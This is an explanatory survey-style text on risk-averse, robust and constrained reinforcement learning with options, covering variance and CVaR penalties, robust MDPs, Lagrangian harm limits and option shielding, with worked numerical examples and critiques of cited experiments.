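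In *An Alternative to Variance*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) name this sensitivity as one weakness of variance penalties and find that they can also hinder learning. They propose penalising the Gini deviation instead, which is half the average gap between two independent returns. It grows in proportion to the rewards, while variance grows with their square. The second route has a Gini deviation of 18, so with the same weight it scores −21.8 and the agent prefers it. In their tests, an agent with this penalty achieved high returns at low risk where other methods failed to learn a reasonable policy.

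Penalising variance also penalises unexpectedly high returns. A one-in-ten chance of a bonus of 200, with no possible loss, scores 20 − 360 = −340, so the agent would choose no bonus at all. Safe Option-Critic's pseudo-code could produce this mistake at the goal. Suppose an early episode of the four-rooms test starts next to the goal, and the agent steps in while its value estimates are still zero. The squared error is 50² = 2,500, so the penalty is 250. This outweighs the action's advantage, which is at most 50, and the update makes stepping into the goal less likely. The Gini deviation doesn't distinguish gains from losses either, though it penalises the bonus of 200 far less.

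Replacing variance with another measure doesn't make the effect of caution easier to test. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) compares nine measures, including variance and the Gini deviation. It reports that adding noise to some simulated robot tasks stopped both ordinary and cautious agents from learning, which made it hard to tell what caution had contributed. This may be one reason so many tests of these methods have the agent choose between crossing an area with random rewards and taking a safe detour.

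None of these measures can detect a harm that the reward leaves out. If the designer sets no penalty for breaking a vase, breaking it changes neither the return nor its variance.

A variance penalty also gives little weight to very rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 has a variance of about 1, the same as a coin toss for a gain or loss of 1. Their averages are almost equal too, so the agent would rate the two bets almost equally, even though one can lose 1,000 and the other only 1.

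## How are options trained for worst cases and wrong models?

A variance penalty handles randomness whose odds the agent can learn. If a robot slips on a patch of ice one time in ten, it can learn that rate with enough practice. A robot that trains in a simulator has a second problem, because the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, and practice in the simulator cannot reveal the error.

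*Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) calls this second problem parameter uncertainty, because the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, may be wrong. Its method builds directly on Option-Critic. Two other methods, one for wrong models and one for chance, train options differently.

### The worst of a set of models

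The standard tool for wrong models is the robust Markov decision process. It has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, but replaces the single transition rule with an uncertainty set 𝒫(s,a), which contains every rule that the designer thinks might hold for action a in state s. The robust value of a policy assumes the worst rule in each set:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ min_{p∈𝒫(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

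Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 10 or to a state worth 0, and the designer knows only that the chance of the good state is between 0.6 and 0.9. Without discounting, the action's robust value is 6.

This formula picks the worst rule separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that designers give the set this kind of structure to keep the problem computable. (Some methods pick the worst case separately only for each state, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) notes.)

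Letting the worst case change from step to step makes the robust value more pessimistic. If an agent has to balance a pole of unknown length, the worst case may be a long pole on one step and a short one on the next. A real pole's length is fixed, so the agent's average return with any pole in the set is at least the robust value, and may be much higher.

### Between the average and the worst case

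A worst-case policy may sacrifice a lot to prepare for a model that is almost certainly false. If the designer can assign a probability P(p) to each model p, an alternative is to minimise the average loss over models, where the loss C is the discounted sum of costs in an episode:

Σ_p P(p) E[C | p]

Hiraoka and colleagues call this the soft robust loss. Dynamics randomisation is a common version in robotics, which *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes as maximising expected performance over a distribution of physical settings. Good average performance can hide disastrous performance in a rare model.

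Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. It equals the ordinary average at ε = 1 and approaches the worst case as ε shrinks. Suppose a robot may have to work on any of ten equally likely floors, and a designer compares three policies by their expected loss on each floor.

| Policy | Loss on floors 1–8 | Loss on floor 9 | Loss on floor 10 | Average | CVaR, worst 20% | Worst case |
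|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 40 | 100 | 22 | 70 | 100 |
| Careful | 30 | 30 | 50 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| Timid | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The average favours the fast policy, the worst case favours the timid one, and CVaR favours the careful one.

Each case in this table is an environment, and its loss is already averaged over chance. CVaR can also be applied to chance within a single environment, as in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses it to limit the cost of the unluckiest episodes. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead applies it to the models that remain plausible given the data. A low CVaR over chance doesn't imply a low CVaR over models, or vice versa.

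### Robust Options Policy Iteration

Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, took the worst-case approach, in what they believed was the first work on options that are robust to a wrong model. Bacon and Precup were among the authors, but the algorithm, Robust Options Policy Iteration (ROPI), is not a version of Option-Critic. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent collects experience in a nominal model, the designer's best single guess.
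2. It trains a critic on that experience with a robust TD error, δ = r + γ min_p Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) − V(s).
3. It improves the options and the policy that chooses among them by policy gradient, using the robust critic.

The agent never has to act in the bad models, but it must be able to calculate where each step it takes would have led under each model in the set.

#### What the convergence proof assumes

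Mankowitz and colleagues show that the policy gradient theorem keeps its form if the values are robust and the state weights come from the worst-case transitions. They then state that ROPI converges, in the sense that the gradient of the worst-case return tends to zero. As with the original 1999 result, the policy it reaches may not be the best one. The conditions include:

- a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters;
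- a critic of the special form matched to the actor, able to represent the optimal values;
- step sizes that shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite;
- an environment in which the agent keeps returning to every state, whatever its policy.

Even with these conditions, the theorem seems too strong. This counterexample is not in the paper. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B, and the uncertainty set contains both possibilities. Moving left gives a reward of 1 in room A and 0 in room B, and moving right does the reverse. The agent's policy ignores which room it is in and moves left with probability q. Its worst-case return is the smaller of q and 1 − q.

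That return is highest at q = 0.5, where the slope jumps from +1 to −1 without passing through zero. The gradient therefore never tends to zero as an agent settles on the best policy. The slope jumps because a small change in the policy changes which model is worst, and none of the conditions rules this out.

The experiments also don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't support their results. Mankowitz and colleagues used a constant step size in one test and a deep network in the other, and the agents visited states according to the nominal model instead of the worst-case one.

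#### Poles and robot arms

The first test used CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The uncertainty set contained five pole lengths, sampled between 0.5 and 5 metres, and the nominal pole was 0.5 metres long. Mankowitz and colleagues deliberately gave the agent a policy too simple for the task. The policy pushed left or right with fixed probabilities regardless of the state, and it failed at every pole length.

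They then let the agent learn two such policies as options, together with a line dividing the states between them. One option learned to always push right and the other to always push left. With robust training, these options balanced poles across the whole range. The researchers were surprised that options trained only on the 0.5-metre pole, without robust training, did so too, even after a search over all the learning settings. Mankowitz and colleagues think this happened because the division is coarse. A longer pole moves differently, but it usually stays on the side of the line where the same push is correct.

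The second test trained deep networks on two tasks, CartPole and Acrobot. In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing itself up, and the uncertain setting was the mass of one link, with five samples between 1 and 5 kilograms. An ordinary DQN alternated between the two tasks and mastered neither. A network with a separate output layer for each task learned both, but did worse as the pole length or arm mass moved away from its nominal value, especially in CartPole. Adding the robust TD error prevented this decline across the tested range.

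The last comparison is good evidence for robust training because only the TD error changed. But it is not evidence for lasting behaviours, because each "option" was an output layer that controlled one whole task, so the agent did not need to learn when to stop an option or which one to choose next.

### Limiting the worst cases with Option-Critic

Hiraoka and colleagues wanted options that do well on average without failing badly in rare environments. Their method, Option-Critic with a CVaR constraint (OC3), solves

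minimise E[C], subject to CVaR_ε(C) ≤ ζ

where ζ is the loss tolerance. In the example with ten floors, a tolerance of 60 would rule out the fast policy, and OC3 would prefer the careful policy to the timid one because its average loss is lower. A tolerance of 80 would allow the fast policy, and no policy in the table could meet a tolerance of 39.

#### The extra variables

To calculate CVaR directly, the agent would need to know where the worst cases begin. A known formula avoids this by letting a variable ν stand for the boundary:

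CVaR_ε(C) = min_ν { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / ε }

If ν is 40 for the fast policy, only the tenth floor is above the boundary, and it is above by 60. The average excess over all ten floors is therefore 6, so the formula gives 40 + 6/0.2 = 70, as in the table.

A second variable, λ, sets a price on exceeding the tolerance (a Lagrange multiplier). The agent then minimises

E[C] + λ ( ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / ε − ζ )

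Option-Critic still can't solve this problem, because the penalty depends on the loss over the whole episode, which the current state doesn't include. Hiraoka and colleagues therefore add a running balance x to the state. It starts at ν, and each cost c changes it to (x − c)/γ. If the balance is negative when the episode ends, the agent receives a penalty of λ|x|/ε.

Ignoring discounting, an episode with a loss of 100 and ν = 40 ends with a balance of −60. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the added penalty is 30.

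Including the balance in the state and the penalty in the costs makes the objective an ordinary sum of costs again. Hiraoka and colleagues derive gradients for the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options. The first two gradients have the same form as in Option-Critic, except that losses averaged over the possible models replace the values, and the signs reverse because lower losses are better. The options can respond to the balance, so the agent can change its behaviour when it has already lost a lot.

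The agent collects episodes in environments drawn from P(p), updates its options with PPOC, and then adjusts ν and λ. The multiplier λ rises while the tolerance is exceeded and falls otherwise. The boundary ν should move until a fraction ε of episodes have a loss above it. However, the printed formula counts every episode for which max(0, C − ν) is at least zero, which is all of them, so taken literally it would keep raising ν. The condition should be C ≥ ν.

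#### Bad luck and bad models in the same limit

OC3 measures CVaR over episodes, so it doesn't distinguish an unlucky episode from a bad environment. Suppose there are ten equally likely floors. On nine of them, the robot loses 10 in most episodes but falls one time in ten and loses 110, for an average loss of 20. On the tenth floor it always loses 50. The tenth floor has the highest average loss, but 90 per cent of the worst tenth of episodes are falls on the other nine. The CVaR is 104, and the agent can lower it mostly by avoiding those falls.

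The theory also assumes that a new model is drawn at every state. Suppose one floor in ten is so slippery that the robot slips at every step, and two slips in a row make it fall. A real floor stays the same from step to step, so the robot falls within two steps 10 per cent of the time. If a new floor were drawn at each step, the robot would fall only 1 per cent of the time.

In their experiments, Hiraoka and colleagues drew the settings once per episode, which is more realistic but breaks the assumption behind their gradient theorems. The method may still work, since the agent learns from complete episodes with consistent settings. Hiraoka and colleagues don't prove that training converges or that the final options will meet the tolerance.

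#### Results on simulated robots

Hiraoka and colleagues tested OC3 on a cheetah, a walker and the hopping robot with slippery blocks from the PPOC experiments. Settings such as torso mass and ground friction varied between episodes. They were drawn either from a continuous distribution or from two values, a common one with a 90 per cent probability and a rare one. The three environments and two types of distribution gave six tasks, and each method was trained 36 times on each task.

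They compared OC3 with three other methods, all built on PPOC. The first minimised the average loss. The second assumed the worst settings at every step, as Mankowitz and colleagues did. The third trained only on the worst tenth of episodes. For each task, they set OC3's tolerance to the best CVaR any of these methods reached, with ε = 0.1.

OC3 met its tolerance in 213 of 216 runs. It scored better on average than both worst-case methods, and it did better in the worst tenth of episodes than the method that minimised the average loss.

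Options trained for the average case made the hopping robot run with its torso bent far forward. It jumped the block easily at the common friction of 2.0, but slipped and fell at the rare friction of 0.1. With OC3, the robot kept its torso upright. It landed on the block and slid across at the common friction, and at the rare one it stopped in front of the block without falling.

The third method minimises CVaR directly, yet OC3 achieved a lower CVaR in every task, so the third method did not find the best possible policy. Because it discards nine tenths of its episodes, part of OC3's advantage may come from learning from more data.

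The tolerances were also set relative to the other methods and could be very loose. For the cheetah with common and rare settings, OC3 only had to keep its average score in the worst tenth of episodes above −215.

### Did the options matter?

NeurIPS reviewers of *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019) objected mainly that its algorithm, OC3, adds little to a CVaR method that Chow and Ghavamzadeh published in 2014 for agents without options. That method already used ν, λ and an enlarged state. One reviewer asked why the usual Option-Critic algorithm couldn't run on the enlarged problem. Another questioned the assumption of a new model at every state.

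The objection is largely right about the mathematics. The paper adds the extension to uncertain models, the option gradients for the average over those models, and tests of robust options on robots with many joints. Earlier tests had used only simple tasks such as CartPole. The reviewers still considered the paper worth publishing.

A more damaging question was why the cheetah and walker needed options at all. One reviewer asked how a CVaR method without options would perform, but the published comparison doesn't include one. OC3 with a single option would have been easy to add. A second control should end OC3's options at every step, because Liu and Jing found that Option-Critic keeps its gains in the four rooms even when every option ends after one step. Without these controls, the results support CVaR training but provide little evidence about options.

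Hiraoka and colleagues found that the options had recognisable roles. One of the cheetah's options made it run, and another steadied its body, mainly when the settings were unusual. They suggest these roles could help people analyse and maintain the robot. The evidence again consists of selected examples.

No later work through 2026 appears to repeat or extend ROPI or OC3. Ammoura and colleagues describe their learned penalty for ending options as a step towards robust hierarchical learning, but they use neither an uncertainty set nor CVaR. Their agents also kept training after the goal or obstacles moved, which tests how quickly an agent adapts. A robust policy must cope with the change before any further training, and this is especially important when a single failure could destroy a robot.

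### Playing to reach a target

Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2017), in *Situationally Aware Options*, address chance in a known environment. Their agent maximises the probability that its total reward reaches a target within a fixed number of steps:

maximise P(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ≥ target)

This makes the agent's attitude to risk depend on its situation. Suppose that on its last move it can take 5 points for certain or a one-in-four chance of 12, which is worth 3 on average. It takes the certain 5 if it needs 4 more points, but gambles if it needs 10.

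Such choices depend on the reward accumulated so far, so the state includes it, much as OC3's state includes a balance. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it has reached the target and 0 otherwise, and it can be trained with an ordinary policy gradient.

The agent starts with a set of options and doesn't learn when they end, so this method is further from Option-Critic than OC3 is. It learns which option to choose and a setting for how forcefully to carry it out. Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor prove that learning converges to a locally optimal solution if both sets of step sizes shrink suitably and the agent learns the forcefulness settings faster. They mention risk as a possible use, but their experiments study what they call vigour.

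#### Football and a bottomless pit

In a simulated football game, a striker faced a goalkeeper for up to 150 steps. Its three options were to move to the ball, dribble or shoot, and it learned how hard to kick while dribbling. When its team was a goal behind, it dribbled hard and scored in about 74 of 100 test episodes, and the goalkeeper caught the ball in 21. When its team was a goal ahead, it dribbled gently, stood on the ball and used 142 of the 150 steps on average. Per 100 episodes, it then scored about once and lost the ball to the goalkeeper about seven times.

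The agent seems to have trained separately for each score, so the test doesn't show one policy changing how it plays during a match. The reward at every step also depended on whether the agent was winning or losing, which by itself encourages different play.

An agent that maximised expected reward scored only 1.7 goals per 100 episodes when its team was behind. Its average reward was −0.3, against 6.3 for the agent with a target, so it had failed even to maximise expected reward. It had learned to collect the small rewards for dribbling and approaching the ball. The target helped the agent escape a poor solution, which is useful but different from handling risk well.

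In the second test, wind pushed the agent towards a pit as it headed for the goal. The agent with a target reached the goal in only 132 of 1,000 episodes, compared with 13 for an agent that maximised expected reward. Only the agent with a target could adjust the strength of its eastward moves, so again the objective may not explain the difference.

The objective has two serious safety faults. It treats missing the target by one point the same as missing it by a thousand, so it doesn't train the agent to prefer a mild failure to a catastrophe. The agent also takes greater risks when things are going badly, because a gamble may be its only remaining chance of reaching the target.

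### What the guarantees cover

An exact robust value gives the strongest guarantee in this area, a lower bound on the average return in every model in the set. The bound doesn't apply to single episodes, so an agent that averages 50 in the worst model may still have terrible episodes there, as long as good ones make up for them.

The performance floor also depends on a set of models chosen before training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the robust objective as performance in the worst case of a "predefined uncertainty set". In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designer sets the size of this set with a "robustness budget", which limits how far a model may differ from the nominal one. A larger budget covers more models but usually gives a more cautious policy.

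A common way to measure the difference between a model p and the nominal model p₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/p₀). With this measure, no finite budget can prepare the agent for an event that the nominal model treats as impossible. If the nominal model gives a robot a 1 per cent chance of falling, a budget of 0.1 allows that chance to rise to about 8 per cent. But if the nominal model gives a fall zero probability, any model that allows one has infinite divergence.

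*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves limits on how efficiently any method can learn robust policies for KL uncertainty sets. When some transitions are possible but very rare, the amount of data needed can rise sharply even if the budget stays the same.

ROPI's sets contained only five pole lengths or five masses, so training did not cover the values between them. The agents did well across the tested range, but this experimental result does not guarantee good performance at untested values.

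OC3's limit is weaker still, because it applies to an average over the designer's distribution. The cheetah had three settings, each with a 10 per cent chance of taking its rare value. If the settings were independent, all three were rare in one episode in a thousand. Those episodes make up at most 1 per cent of the worst tenth, so the agent could meet the limit while doing very badly in all of them.

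Hiraoka and colleagues tested their options outside the training distribution by drawing settings uniformly from ranges of different widths, some wider than those used in training. OC3 did better than average-case training when the ranges were wide. This suggests that caution learned in one set of environments can carry over to similar ones, but it doesn't guarantee good performance in any particular environment.

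These methods cover only the settings that the designer thought to vary. A robot trained on many levels of friction has no protection against a faulty camera or a person stepping into its path unless the models include them. Robust methods also don't help with harms that the reward leaves out, because those harms don't lower the reward in any of the models.

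## How can a safety limit be imposed on learned options?

If the reward doesn't account for broken vases, a designer can count them separately. At each step, the agent receives a reward r and a cost c, which might be 1 when a vase breaks and 0 otherwise. It tries to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost under a limit d. This spares the designer from deciding how much reward a vase is worth, though they still have to anticipate that vases might break.

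### A price on harm

A Markov decision process with such costs and limits is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the standard form, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out, the agent's problem is to

maximise E[Σ_t γᵗ r_t], subject to E[Σ_t γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

The second expectation is the expected harm, J_c, which is discounted so that later harm counts for less. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) used a discount factor of 0.9 for harm in one of its agents. At that rate, a collision 50 steps ahead counts for about half a per cent of an immediate one.

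The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on each unit of harm. (This λ is unrelated to the discount factor that Harb and colleagues gave to deliberation costs.) The agent improves its policy for the reward r − λc, measures the harm that results, and changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α_λ (J_c − d))

The price rises while expected harm exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.

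Suppose each episode begins with a choice between two options. Option 1 has a return of 7 and a harm of 3, and option 2 has a return of 5 and no harm. With a penalty weight of λ, they score 7 − 3λ and 5, so the agent prefers option 1 when λ is below 2/3 and option 2 when it is above. If the harm limit is 1, λ starts at 0 and the step size α_λ is 0.1, the agent picks option 1 in the first four episodes, which raises λ to 0.8. It then picks option 2 twice, which lowers λ to 0.6, and returns to option 1. From then on, it picks option 1 in every third episode.

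The agent alternates between a policy that causes three times the permitted harm and one that causes none. The average harm over each cycle is exactly 1, but neither policy meets the limit without giving up reward. The best policy that meets the limit picks option 1 with probability 1/3, for a return of about 5.67. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that an optimal policy may have to randomise in this way. They link this to having several constraints, but one is enough in this example. A policy over options that always picks the highest-scoring option can't represent this mixture.

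*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out a related problem: methods that adjust a policy and the penalty for violating constraints together can do well on a weak measure of regret and still violate their constraints heavily while they learn. In the example, the harmless episodes offset the harmful ones in the average without repairing what the agent broke.

### A constrained version of Option-Critic

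No published version of Option-Critic appears to limit a harm signal separate from the reward, at least among preprints. Harb and colleagues started with a constraint on how often options end, but replaced it with a fixed penalty. Hiraoka and colleagues learned a multiplier, but used it to limit the worst cases of the task loss. Jain and colleagues penalised variability without setting a limit.

Several other hierarchical methods do limit harm:

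- Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, combine a search for a route within the limit with a lower-level agent that moves between nearby states. The designer can change the limit without retraining.
- In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a high-level controller sets subgoals for a low-level one, and the limit covers the harm from both.
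- *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (2023) plans with options by simulating them. It adjusts a price during the search, then picks the option with the highest return among those whose estimated harm fits the budget.

The following derivation of a constrained Option-Critic is therefore not from a published paper, though it needs only results that already exist. Both gradient theorems hold for any reward that adds up over time, and Bacon and colleagues remark that one can add further differentiable terms to the objective. While λ is fixed, r − λc is a reward like any other, so it can replace r in both theorems. Values are sums of rewards, so for a given set of options and a given policy over them the new option value splits in two:

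Q_reward(s,ω) − λ Q_cost(s,ω)

Q_cost(s,ω) is the discounted harm to expect if ω runs from s and the agent then carries on as usual. A second critic learns it by temporal differences, with the target

c + γ { (1 − β_ω(s′)) Q_cost(s′,ω) + β_ω(s′) V_cost(s′) }

where V_cost(s′) is the expected harm after choosing an option afresh. A single critic trained on r − λc would have to relearn its values at every change of price, while two critics let the agent apply a new price at once.

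The rest of the algorithm changes as follows:

1. The intra-option policy makes an action more likely in proportion to its value for reward minus λ times its value for harm.
2. The termination function follows the signal A_reward − λA_cost + η, where η is the deliberation cost and A_cost(s′,ω) = Q_cost(s′,ω) − V_cost(s′) is the extra harm from continuing instead of choosing afresh.
3. The policy over options favours the option with the highest Q_reward − λQ_cost.
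4. After a batch of episodes, the agent compares the harm it measured with d and adjusts λ.

Lagrangian PPO, which has no options, already trains its actions on the same combination. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* describes the training signal as the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.

The reward critic and the harm critic must assume the same choice of next option after an option stops. The general definition of a harm critic in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* assumes that the agent will next take the least harmful action. If an Option-Critic agent's harm critic assumed the least harmful option while its reward critic assumed the most rewarding one, stopping would seem to offer a return of 7 with no harm, a combination that neither option provides. Jain and Precup's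 pseudo-code has the same mismatch, with variance in place of harm.

The multiplier that enforces the safety limit should also change slowly. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that very frequent updates, based on many samples from older policies, made the multipliers overshoot and kept them from settling. Option-Critic already learns its values faster than its options, and the multiplier would have to be learned more slowly than both. As with the original algorithm, there is no proof that all the parts converge together.

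### How a charge for stopping can delay a safe exit

The deliberation cost η, which keeps options from shrinking to single steps, can also keep a harmful option running. Suppose option 1 is already running when the agent reaches the state in the example, and the price of harm is 0.8. Option 1 now scores 7 − 0.8 × 3 = 4.6, which is 0.4 less than option 2. An agent that always chooses the best option would pick option 2 afresh, so the reward advantage of option 1 is 7 − 5 = 2 and its cost advantage is 3 − 0 = 3. With a deliberation cost of 0.5, the termination signal is

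2 − 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 = +0.1

The deliberation cost raises the penalty weight at which the signal favors ending option 1 from 0.67 to 0.83. Between those values, the agent keeps option 1, the more harmful option, even though it would not choose it now.

Late exits don't necessarily make the limit fail. If they push average harm above d, the penalty weight keeps rising until option 1 becomes more likely to stop. But the limit covers all of the agent's behaviour, so if the agent does little harm elsewhere, the average may meet the limit while the penalty weight is still 0.8. The agent then never learns to leave option 1 in this state.

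Even with the right signal, a termination function that has learned to keep an option going changes slowly. If β is 0.01 in every state ahead, the option will last 100 more steps on average. Suppose the signal is −0.4, β is a logistic function of a stored number, and the step size is 0.1. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 in one state takes about 2,700 visits to that state, because the logistic function is nearly flat at the start.

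One remedy is to waive the deliberation cost whenever A_cost is positive, so that the agent is never penalised for switching to a less harmful option. The signal in the example would then be −0.4. However, noise in the harm critic would often make A_cost positive, which could bring back some of the drift towards one-step options. The learned deliberation cost that Ammoura and colleagues proposed might work better. If the agent computed it from Q_reward − λQ_cost, the penalty for leaving option 1 would be zero, because option 2 scores higher. But the learned penalty takes time to adjust when λ changes. Nobody appears to have tested either idea with a separate harm signal.

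### Shielding an option before it starts

A designer can instead intervene when the agent chooses an option. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, extending an older technique called probabilistic logic shielding. In that technique, the designer writes rules such as "moving into a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe", and a program combines them with sensor readings to calculate P(safe|s,a), the probability that an action is safe.

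The older shield checks only the next action. A car can accelerate towards a green light without breaking any rule and then be unable to stop when the light turns red. Ascari and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that every step of an option will be safe:

P(safe|s,ω) = E[ P(safe|s,a) { β_ω(s′) + (1 − β_ω(s′)) P(safe|s′,ω) } ]

If the option stops in s′, it can do no more harm, so the probability that its remaining steps are safe is 1. If it continues, the formula applies again from s′. A safety critic learns these probabilities with temporal-difference updates, without a model of the environment.

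Suppose an option takes the agent five cells up a road, and a pedestrian stands in the fifth. The first four moves are safe, so a one-step shield blocks nothing until the agent is next to the pedestrian. The safety critic learns a value of 0 for the last move, then for the move before it, and so on back to the start of the road. The agent can then avoid the option before taking the first step.

The shield multiplies each option's probability of being chosen by its estimated safety, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. It therefore blocks an option completely only if its estimated safety is 0. Suppose the policy picks a dangerous option 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent, with estimated safety of 0.1 and 1 respectively. The shielded agent still picks the dangerous option 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1) = 47 per cent of the time. A stricter shield could block any option whose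 estimated safety is below a threshold, but the designer would have to make sure that some option always remained.

#### What the method assumes

Ascari and colleagues supply the options and leave learning them to future work. They prove that the recursion has exactly one solution if every option ends within some fixed number of steps, and that repeated exact updates reach it within that number of rounds. This makes the estimate well defined but doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves safely. The product is a probability only if the safety of each step is independent of the others, given the path. In the experiments, the rules were correct and the sensors had no noise.

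Ascari and colleagues say that their method could easily be combined with one that learns options. This would be harder with Option-Critic than they suggest. An option's safety does not depend on the policy over options, so a critic can train in advance on data from any such policy. But safety does depend on the intra-option policy and the termination function, and Option-Critic changes both throughout training, so earlier safety estimates might no longer be accurate.

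If termination collapse makes β equal 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to the safety of a single step. The deliberation cost would therefore help the shield account for later steps, though it also makes a bad option harder to leave.

#### Results on two maps

The tests used LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent started from a fixed cell and received a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. It had four options, each for driving to the next intersection in one direction. Half of the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, violated the safety rules, or reached a step limit.

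The larger map, 43 cells wide, also had a military zone that was always off limits. On the smaller map, 23 cells wide, the agent repeated its previous action 30 per cent of the time, regardless of the action it chose, so it could fail to brake. Ascari and colleagues trained every method with PPO for 500,000 steps, using ten random seeds. One shielded agent had a safety critic trained in advance, and another learned its critic during the task.

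On the large map, the agent with the pretrained critic had almost no violations. The agent that learned its critic online had 87 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options, and 83 per cent fewer than an agent with the same options and a Lagrangian penalty for violations. Both shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal. Agents with the older one-step shield had few violations but never learned the task.

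On the small map, every method learned an optimal or nearly optimal policy, which makes their violations easier to compare. The pretrained shield reduced violations by 99 per cent compared with the Lagrangian agent and by 98 per cent compared with the one-step shield. The online shield reduced them by 80 and 75 per cent, respectively.

The online results are safer to rely on because Ascari and colleagues don't say whether the pretrained agent's count includes violations during pretraining. The percentages may also overstate the difference in risk per episode. Every agent had the same number of steps and a violation ended the episode, so an agent that failed early started more episodes and had more chances to fail.

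### Violations during training

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) describes the main weakness of the Lagrangian method. The method makes the policy safe once learning has converged, but it doesn't guarantee that policies are safe during training. In practice these often break the limit, since the penalty for harm may still be too low to outweigh the reward gained by causing it.

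The Lagrangian agents in LogiCity show how hard this is to fix by tuning. These results are from the large map with a limit of zero, averaged over three seeds. The return is higher the sooner the agent reaches the goal, and 0 if it never does.

| Step size of the multiplier | Return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

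The two middle returns are almost exactly two thirds and one third of the highest, which suggests that two of the three agents solved the task at the second setting and one at the third. Raising the Lagrangian penalty faster reduced violations largely by producing agents that never reached the goal. Even these agents broke the rules about 200 times, although the limit was zero. Fixed penalties did no better on this map, where every penalty from 0.1 to 1.0 per violation left the agent with a return of zero. On the small map, the agents learned the task under all 16 Lagrangian settings, with between 77 and 95 violations in each.

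Part of the shield's advantage is that its program specifies which neighbouring cells are forbidden, while the Lagrangian agent has to learn this from violations. The one-step shield has the same rules, so the 75 per cent reduction on the small map is better evidence that evaluating whole options helps. A shield seems to be the better way to limit harm during training where a designer can write reliable rules. The Lagrangian method only requires that harm can be measured after it occurs, so it can cover harms that nobody knows how to predict with rules.

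A shield whose critic learns online is not safe from the start either. The critic learns from steps the agent has already taken, so at first it can't detect a dangerous option.

Chow and colleagues propose a different remedy for agents without options. They start with a policy that already meets the limit and allow only updates that keep future harm within a budget in every state, so every policy during training meets the limit, apart from estimation errors. Applying this to Option-Critic would require initial options that are already safe, but its options normally start out random.

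### An average limit and a single disaster

A limit on expected harm permits rare disasters. An agent that does no harm in 99 episodes out of 100 and a harm of 100 in the other has an expected harm of 1, so it meets a limit of 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such limits soft because they allow the agent to visit very costly states if it does so rarely. It contrasts them with constraints on whole trajectories, which can require low harm on every trajectory. Kushwaha and colleagues add constraints that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between cars. They note that these are hard to learn and that designers often enforce them with a separate filter.

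A designer can also limit the CVaR of harm. In the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the agent above does an average harm of 20, so a CVaR limit of 10 would rule it out. Lu and colleagues' hierarchical method supports such limits. OC3 could probably impose them on learned options if its running balance tracked harm instead of task loss, but Hiraoka and colleagues did not try this.

The option shield checks each option separately and sets no limit for the episode as a whole, so small risks add up. If an agent runs 20 options in a row and each is 99 per cent safe, the chance of at least one violation is 18 per cent. The shield also does not account for how serious a violation is, which a cost signal can do. It treats an option that might scratch a parked car the same as one that might hit a child if both are equally likely to break a rule.

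### When the safety critic is wrong

Suppose the harm critic estimates the harm of option 1 as 1 when it is really 3. With the multiplier λ at 0.8, option 1 scores 7 − 0.8 = 6.2, and the agent chooses it. But λ depends on measured harm, so it keeps rising as long as the average measured harm is above the limit. When λ reaches 2, the agent is about to switch to option 2. The increase in λ makes up for the critic's mistake, but only after a long period of excess harm, and the agent then weights every correctly estimated harm far too heavily.

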